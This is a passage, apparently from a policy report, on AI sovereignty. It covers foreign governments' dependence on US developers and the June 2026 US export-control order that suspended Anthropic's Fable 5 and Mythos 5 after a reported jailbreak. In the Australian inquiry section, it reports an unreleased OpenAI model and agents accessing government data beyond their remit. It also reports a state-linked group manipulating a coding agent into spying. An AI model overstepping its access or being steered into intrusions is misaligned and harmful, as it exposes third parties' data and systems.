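OpenAI's advantage could still shrink, because old models lose value quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, by the end of the five-year Inception42 agreement, training a model as good as the one OpenAI supplied at the start would take less than 1 per cent of the original computing power. If OpenAI stopped improving its models, Abu Dhabi could soon get equally good ones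 from many other suppliers.

However, the Emirates have given up some of their freedom to switch suppliers. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) write in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a report for the Tony Blair Institute, that the Emirates accepted export controls and limits on working with China in return for secure access to American computing power. This weakens their alternatives to American suppliers, since several of the strongest models they could run without an American company are Chinese. Song and colleagues contrast the Emirates with Singapore, which works with both American and Chinese suppliers.

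### The comparison with oil concessions

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the "sovereign AI" that American companies now sell to governments with oil concessions in the twentieth-century Middle East, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land that held oil. Its main example is the chipmaker Nvidia. It draws on Nvidia's blog posts about sovereign AI from 2019 to December 2025, as well as material from cloud companies and model developers. Its evidence is therefore much better on how companies market AI than on what the contracts contain.

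Aramco's and Nvidia's marketing is similar, but we can't infer much from this about who will hold the power later, because politicians and companies promise modernisation in nearly every industry. Aramco described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernise the country, and Nvidia talks about its government customers in much the same way. In both cases, the ruler or government could use the story too.

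Yew and colleagues are more convincing on the transfer of skills. British oil companies trained local workers mainly to be more productive, and few learned to run an oil operation. Research and engineering stayed abroad, so countries that later nationalised their oil still needed foreign experts. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and the companies it supports there use models such as Nvidia's Hindi model. Its NeMo tools for building models are open source, but a licence to use them in production starts at $4,500 per chip per year.

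After its nationalisation, Aramco began scoring its suppliers on how many Saudis they trained, how much research they did in the country and how much they paid Saudi staff. Yew and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. Chile's memorandum offers fairly little by that standard, because its courses for civil servants would cover how to use AI tools, check their output and protect sensitive information. ADNOC's agreement goes further by including joint development of AI systems, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026). Its value by the same standard depends on whether ADNOC's engineers could do the same work with a rival's model.

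Yew and colleagues also describe how the Anglo-Persian Oil Company used complicated royalty formulas in Iran, which shifted arguments from control to arithmetic. They see a parallel in cloud companies that sell encryption and local storage as "sovereignty controls" while remaining subject to US law. Song and colleagues similarly worry that firms sell "sovereignty as a service" in packages that look like autonomy but deepen dependence.

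The comparison with oil companies fails on what the foreign company wants from the host country. Yew and colleagues accept that oil companies came for a resource in the host's ground, whereas AI companies present themselves as suppliers of one. But they argue that AI companies also extract resources from the host, such as data, labour and energy. This is plausible for ADNOC, whose project will process decades of data from thousands of wells. However, the announcements don't give OpenAI the right to train its general models on the data, and without that right the data are quite unlike exported oil.

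I think the more serious difference is how a host government can escape its dependence on a company. A government that took over an oil field could keep selling the oil, so nationalisation was a real threat once it had enough engineers. Before then, it could not easily replace the concession holder, because the company's rights were exclusive. Governments that host AI developers gain little by seizing anything, but they can often buy from another supplier.

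### How host governments apply pressure

The European Union relies on the size of its market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can request documents and information, test a model itself and order changes. As a last resort, it can restrict a model or make the provider withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million. A company risks a fine even for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information.

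A single country can also close its market quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after explaining its use of data more clearly, giving users a way to object to training on their data, and adding age checks. Italy won these changes without seizing anything, but they cost OpenAI little, so the case doesn't show that a mid-sized country could force a company to make expensive ones.

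Australia used publicity after an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June 2026 during an evaluation by the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. OpenAI said the model had reached no personal health records. A parliamentary inquiry on AI then called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

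Altman declined to appear and sent OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised to the inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI had already confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon promised faster warnings and said that OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such incidents. The company showed some sign of better behaviour. It told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports.

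The inquiry got an apology and promises, but it depended on OpenAI for the facts. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email. A reporting law would help only if the government could also detect or punish a failure to report. Australia can also bargain over its copyright rules, which AI companies want loosened, but its government wants those companies to invest in research in the country.

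### What a company can withhold

A company can respond to pressure by delaying a product, withholding it or leaving the market. Withholding one product harms its business least. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new models for images and text in the European Union because it found the rules there too unpredictable, but it kept selling its other services. A company can also cut off a single customer. Yew and colleagues cite Microsoft's decision in 2025 to end an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service.

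Google's departure from China shows how little leaving can achieve. In January 2010 Google disclosed a cyberattack that it traced to China and announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. In March it began sending users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. The Chinese government kept its censorship rules, and Baidu, a Chinese search engine that already had more users than Google, benefited. Google acted on its threat, but China had a good substitute and did not want Google's service on Google's terms.

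Altman's threat to the European Union was weaker. In May 2023, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating, and would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. Europe had no developer as strong as OpenAI, but other American companies would gladly have taken OpenAI's customers. Woodward and Rogoyski add that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes withdrawal more expensive. A threat to leave is more credible in a small market, where the company loses less and the host may have fewer offers from other developers.

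### How hosts reduce their dependence

In June 2026, an American directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Foreign customers lost access without notice and usually had no claim to compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries can't avoid this risk by training their own frontier models. They estimate that a single model at the late-2027 frontier would cost $1 billion to $3 billion, and that the next would cost more. They recommend cheaper forms of control, although their cost estimates are rough orders of magnitude and some come from consultancies.

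| What the state buys | Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate |
|---|---|
| Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| An open-weight model adapted to national languages or needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
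| Legal control over data and the power to audit systems | Modest |

Open-weight models are the obvious fallback. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, is capable but trails the best closed models in tests of attack skills. British and American government testers ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. In a separate test of 41 software vulnerabilities, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. The closed models' safeguards were off, and the tests measured only attack skills, so they are only a partial guide to how useful Kimi K3 would be to a ministry.

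Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips implies roughly $2 million to $3 million for 64, though a small buyer would probably pay more. Nearly any state could afford that, but one such installation could serve only a limited number of users. The weights have other drawbacks. Anyone can remove the model's safeguards, China might stop releasing new weights, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves rather than rely on a hosting service.

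Singh and Sengupta (2025) warn in *Sovereign AI* that even if a domestically run model starts under national control, updates and links to outside services can gradually bring back foreign influence. A government can refuse the updates, but then its model falls behind. The government therefore needs people who can test each new version and decide whether to accept it, so spending on evaluation matters about as much as spending on machines.

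Small countries can share the cost of building AI data centres. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 chips each, as part of a programme meant to raise €200 billion. They would be large by most countries' standards, but Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre already has about 550,000 chips. Europe would still import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. Members would also have to agree on who gets to use the machines in a crisis, when all of them may want more computing power.

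The remaining option is to negotiate for continued access. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to ask for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. They also recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. The Emirates would struggle to follow all of this advice because they have accepted limits on working with China.

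Such guarantees depend on the promise being kept. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and can still deny it in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own satellite system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington. Building an equivalent of a frontier AI developer would be much harder than building Galileo. Britain has committed £2 billion to public computing and has respected institutes for testing models, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because it can't buy continued access to American models on its own.

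## How a home government controls its AI developers' foreign business

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to an AI model for the first time. Congress and the Commerce Department had designed those controls mostly for goods, software and technical information that leave the country. Lawyers disagree about whether the controls also apply when people abroad use a model that stays on American servers.

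### The American legal machinery

The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian items that also have military uses. One provision lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the statute through the Export Administration Regulations.

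A company usually needs a licence under these rules because BIS has put the item on its control list or because the item is intended for a restricted use or user, such as a Chinese military-intelligence agency. Each listed item has a number that helps determine which destinations require a licence. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review licence applications. Under the rule on deemed exports, a company may need a licence even to show controlled technology to a foreign employee in its American office.

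BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issued a public rule. The company can still export if it obtains a licence, but no company could run a mass-market service if it had to ask permission for each foreign customer.

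Before 2026, these rules affected AI almost entirely through chips. The exception was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list, but it did not cover the use of a model over the internet. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips in foreign data centres, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Many accounts nevertheless treat the May 2025 announcement as the end of the rule.

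### From release to restored access

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations could use it, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence. Until further notice, the letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick included deemed exports, so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. He threatened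 criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

That sentence did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. However, the rules define foreign persons by citizenship, residence status and place of incorporation, which an internet address or payment card does not reliably show. For example, a German engineer in Ohio might use an American employer's account, or an American might log in from Berlin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time.

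If a model had 10 million foreign users, a filter that blocked 99 per cent of them would still let 100,000 through, and the government might treat each one's access as an unlicensed export. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours and kept its other models running.

Negotiations followed, and both sides had reasons to settle. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and investors valued it at more than $900 billion. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government risked damaging confidence in the whole American AI industry.

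Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which Lutnick sent on 26 June. He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained under the controls.

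He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as also covering deemed exports. Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had alarmed the government. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious misuse quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

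Mythos returned on different terms from Fable. On 30 June only a set of American organisations had regained access, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its other partners at home and abroad. Officials still had influence over Mythos's distribution, even though the licence requirement had ended by then and no legal order was in force.

### Competing accounts of the cause

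Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, but officials, the company and the press agree that someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, meaning to get around its safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's security researchers reportedly found the method, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also develops its own AI models.

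David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's account. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic disputes how serious the danger was and how much warning it received. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities.

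Anthropic later tested the claim and reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover only the technique in Amazon's report. But another laboratory could check them, whereas Rasser notes that no independent body had validated the original claim.

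Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. If that is right, the government shut down two models over abilities that a competitor's customers could already use. Some observers suspected retaliation, since Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, but the public evidence doesn't establish the motive.

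### Whether a reply from a model is an export

Suppose an accountant in Toronto sends a question to Fable, which runs on a server in Virginia and sends back a paragraph of text. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what counts as the export. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein distinguished three possibilities in an article for the legal site Lawfare.

| What counts as the export | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
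|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Certain outputs, such as code for a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain those outputs | Lutnick's letter names two models and no specific outputs |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Export rules have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit, because they are the technology itself. But controlling them would not affect the accountant in Toronto, and it might exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw. The argument about outputs relies on the rules' definition of technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If software for cyberattacks is such an item, a model's instructions for building it might qualify as technology. He calls the legal framework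 plausible on its face but doubts that it covers every kind of access.

The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of Fable is probably not an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

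The government could reply that users can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an expert can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code.

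This is a good argument about foreigners inside the United States, but it applies less well to users abroad, such as the accountant in Toronto. Sending object code abroad can still be an ordinary export, so the issue for these users is whether the company sent them anything the rules control.

The US government's main problem in controlling remote access is its own past advice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS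 lacks this authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency arguably already has.

In the letter, Lutnick cited the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule on military-intelligence uses in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for applying the military-intelligence rule to all foreigners, including Canadians.

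Just Security's analysis, published before the text of the letter was public, wrongly predicted that the department would rely on its powers over weapons of mass destruction. It still reached a similar view of the order overall, concluding that the government had used is-informed letters before, but never this broadly.

The government's position has some merit. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that export law has always covered intangible technology and that it is prudent to stop a possible leak first and settle the technical arguments later. This defends the order's speed better than its legal basis. Cato Institute (2026) quotes two lawyers, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who had argued earlier that the rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties". A model that writes new text for millions of strangers does not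 fit that description.

Other statutes might not have served the government any better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on an emergency law that exempts "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may well fall under that exemption. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the government therefore has scattered pieces of authority but no single law that squarely supports the order.

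Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that Congress must clearly authorise a decision of such importance. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, but Rasser still considered the legal question unsettled in late July. Judging by the published arguments, the government has a good case for controlling weights, an arguable case for controlling certain dangerous outputs and a weak case for controlling ordinary replies.

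Although the order's legal basis was weak, Anthropic had little room to act. It called the order disproportionate but complied the same evening. To test the law, it would have had to risk criminal penalties or go to court while its best products were offline.

### The security case and the objections

The government did have grounds for concern about such models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state manipulated the company's coding agent into spying on about 30 organisations in 2025. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, although only a few intrusions succeeded. Anthropic says a preview of Mythos later found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Fable is the same model with stronger safeguards, so a serious jailbreak could give that ability to anyone with an account.

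Nobody outside the government knew how serious a jailbreak had to be to trigger restrictions. In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to regain access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule against narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

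Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, faced similar questions at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, adding that the government had made its own assessment of the risks of the model's spread. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for that work. Anthropic claims that researchers from the centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

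Kessler also testified that the order had gone through no interagency review and that none was required. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy have a formal role in licence applications but need not approve is-informed letters. This does not answer the members of Congress's other question, about interim controls on emerging technology. They read the statute as requiring the Commerce Department to consult other agencies and notify the public before imposing those controls.

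The exemption from review matters because the letter had much larger effects than most licence decisions. Officials can use an is-informed letter to stop a suspicious chip shipment before it leaves port, when there is no time for a long consultation. Here they used one to withdraw a product from what Anthropic said were hundreds of millions of people. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

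Rasser proposes a new agency with legal authority over dangerous models. It would check urgent claims within 72 hours and could then order temporary measures, but would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. For a narrow jailbreak, it might require only a patch and monitoring. Its technical staff could come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had about 30 employees and had received roughly $30 million since 2024. A clear process would also suit Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written days before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

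Security professionals worried more about the people who lost access. More than 100 of them signed an open letter, described in ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), arguing that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and that taking strong tools from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly. In Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, puts China's best models three to eight months behind America's. On that estimate, an 18-day shutdown used up 7 to 20 per cent of the lead defenders had for repairing their systems. Most defenders could use other models meanwhile, so the loss was probably smaller.

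Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The order covered a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That objection is serious for copied model weights but hardly applies to a hosted model, which Anthropic could switch off in an evening.

### The "kill switch" against Europe

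European politicians from rival parties reacted similarly to the shutdown. The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch", and Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral. A spokesperson for the European Commission said the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, thinks they misread it. According to press reports, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. When the company did not, officials needed a legal power they could use immediately, and none clearly allowed them to ban Americans from using an American product at home. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things, and no agency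 can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against unsafe medicines. Export control was available, and it works by distinguishing foreigners from Americans.

On this account, the wording referred to foreigners because of the legal tool the government used, and the government was content for everyone to lose access. Christakis points to a precedent from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely. He still criticises the secrecy, the lack of notice to allies and the use of nationality as a security test.

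His argument about the shutdown itself is persuasive, as far as the press reports are accurate, but it fits the partial exemption less well. From 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, while foreign organisations, including those that had been using it to defend their own systems, had to wait. This shows that officials could restore access to Americans first once they had a list of approved users, though not that they had meant to harm Europe.

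It may not matter much to a foreign ministry whether it loses access through a deliberate attack or as a side effect. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly warned other leaders at the G7 summit that the order showed the danger of relying on American models. But the motive affects how useful the access guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend would be. They might prevent another clumsy response to a safety problem, but they would offer much less protection against a government that wanted to cut its allies off.

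### Voluntary commitments beside the law

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that promised a gentler approach. It directed federal agencies to create a voluntary system in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would then choose "trusted partners" to receive the models early. Rasser notes that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

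Kessler's testimony makes the system look less voluntary. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if companies did not follow the process in the order. A developer may decline the review, but it risks receiving an is-informed letter if it does.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June shows how such control can work without a formal order. Mayer Brown quotes a developer's announcement from that day, which said that the developer had previewed its models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* identifies the developer as OpenAI and describes the partners as government-approved.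 Telling the government who the partners were does not mean that it approved them, so it is unclear how much say officials had over individual customers. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and, Axios reports, said the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable.

In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

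| Measure | Whom it legally binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Anyone who deals in items they cover | In force, but lawyers dispute whether they cover remote use of a model |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule on model weights | Exporters, though the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it | Formally rescinded in November 2026 |
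| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies; developers may choose to take part | A voluntary framework for early access |
| Anthropic's promises of June 2026 | Probably nobody in law | Public commitments by the company |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody | A voluntary agreement |

The chip rule of November 2026 deals with remote access to computing power and attaches the licence requirement to the chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS therefore did not have to decide whether sending a model's answers to a remote user over the internet is an export, and the rule leaves that question open.

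Most of what developers have promised the US government is thus not binding, but officials can threaten them with a measure that is. An American developer breaks no law by refusing the government early access, but officials can do it serious harm within hours without publishing their reasons. This gives the government a strong position in later negotiations, even though it has never shown in court that it could lawfully repeat the June order.

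### China's controls on its own developers

The Chinese government also controls developers based in China, but it has done so more through their domestic business, staff and suppliers than by cutting off foreign users. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The rules do not cover services available only abroad. A developer with customers in both markets must still satisfy the regulator at home, where it usually earns much of its money.

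China also controls technology exports. In 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added several kinds of AI software to its list of restricted exports, including systems that recommend content based on users' data. Companies need a licence to transfer such technology abroad, so the change gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm. This control is closer to the American approach to weights than to the order on Fable, because it applies to handing over the technology.

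The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the United States might detain an executive and use the case in negotiations. Unlike this travel guidance, American deemed-export rules limit what foreign employees may learn.

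Pressure on chip purchases affects developers more directly. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The government wanted them to buy Chinese chips instead. Switching may reduce China's exposure to American export controls in the long run. But it hurts developers if Chinese chips are slower or harder to use for training, and a developer with less computing power has less to sell abroad.

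The US government could have Fable withdrawn after its release, but many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so Beijing would have to stop such a model before publication.

Information about Chinese practice is also less reliable, since much of it comes from press reports about unpublished instructions. The American order was also secret at first, but Bloomberg published the letter within four days, a customer sued within two weeks and legislators questioned the responsible official in public a month later. China's courts are much weaker and its legislature has no opposition, so Chinese developers have fewer ways to contest an order they consider mistaken.

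## When home and host governments give conflicting orders

When a company has people and property in two countries, one government sometimes requires what the other forbids. Suppose the United States ordered an American developer to stop serving a French hospital, and France ordered the developer's French subsidiary to continue. The company would have to break the law in one of the two countries.

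Most disputes are milder than a direct conflict between orders. If one government forbids a service and another merely wants it, the company can obey the first without breaking the second's law. When an American directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, European politicians complained, but no European government appears to have ordered the company to keep the models running.

When a company cannot obey both governments, it will usually obey the one that can hurt it more. Which government that is depends on where the company keeps the assets in question, where the managers who run them live, and what penalties each country can impose. It also depends on how willing each government is to use its power, since a state with plenty of legal power may not want to use it against an ally.

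### Trailers for China and compressors for the Soviet Union

In December 1964 the French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France to export to China, according to Quimbee's summary of the resulting court case, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. Americans owned most of Fruehauf-France, and American law banned trade with China even by foreign companies under American ownership or control. In January 1965 the US Treasury told the parent company in Detroit to stop the deal. The contract was worth about 1.8 million francs, but Berliet threatened to claim more than 5 million if Fruehauf-France broke it.

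The American directors had a majority on the board and were ready to obey the Treasury. Their French colleagues went to a commercial court, which put the company under a temporary administrator for three months so that it would fulfil the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld this decision in May 1965. It reasoned that a breach could ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work, and that judges could protect the company from its majority shareholder.

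The administrator's appointment also solved the American parent's problem. *The Trading with the Enemy Act*, Corcoran's study of the same embargo in Canada, notes that the United States had apparently never enforced the embargo directly against foreign subsidiaries, preferring to act against their American shareholders. Once a French court had taken control away from the parent in Detroit, the Treasury had nobody suitable to punish and dropped the matter.

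Canada had the same dispute with Washington and had less success. It allowed trade with China in non-strategic goods, but according to Corcoran, American rules stopped several exports by American-owned Canadian companies, including a sale of 1,000 motor vehicles. A host country's law gives a subsidiary little protection from such orders unless someone in the host country is willing to use it against the parent company.

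France and the United States clashed again in 1982, this time over a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texan company, had agreed to supply 21 compressors, which it made with technology licensed from its parent in 1976 (Appleton, *Dresser Industries*, 1984).

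The French government requisitioned the compressors, and the subsidiary's employees faced civil and criminal penalties if they disobeyed. President Mitterrand's decision faced opposition in France, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties*, but the first three compressors sailed on 26 August. Two hours later the US Commerce Department asked for an order barring the subsidiary from all trade in American goods and technology, and it obtained the order the same day.

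Twelve days after the original order, the department limited the punishment to oil and gas technology. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban* reported that Reagan wanted to prevent a serious breach with his European allies. By October, French, British, Italian and German companies had all defied the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The US government penalised more of them, then lifted the controls on 13 November, eleven weeks after the ship sailed.

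American judges twice refused to suspend the penalties against Dresser while the case went on. Dresser argued that it should be excused because France had compelled its subsidiary to act, but the US government replied that the subsidiary had encouraged France to issue the requisition order and had not tried to get out of it. If a company quietly invites a host government to give it orders, its home government may therefore treat those orders as a pretext.

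Dresser also objected that the United States had never before tried to control foreign products made with technology that had left the country before any controls existed. A foreign company that already held a copy of American model weights could make the same objection to a new ban. The United States imposed penalties in 1982 despite this objection, but they did not stop the shipment. The factory and workers were in France, so the United States could only punish the shipment after it happened.

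### The oil embargo of 1973

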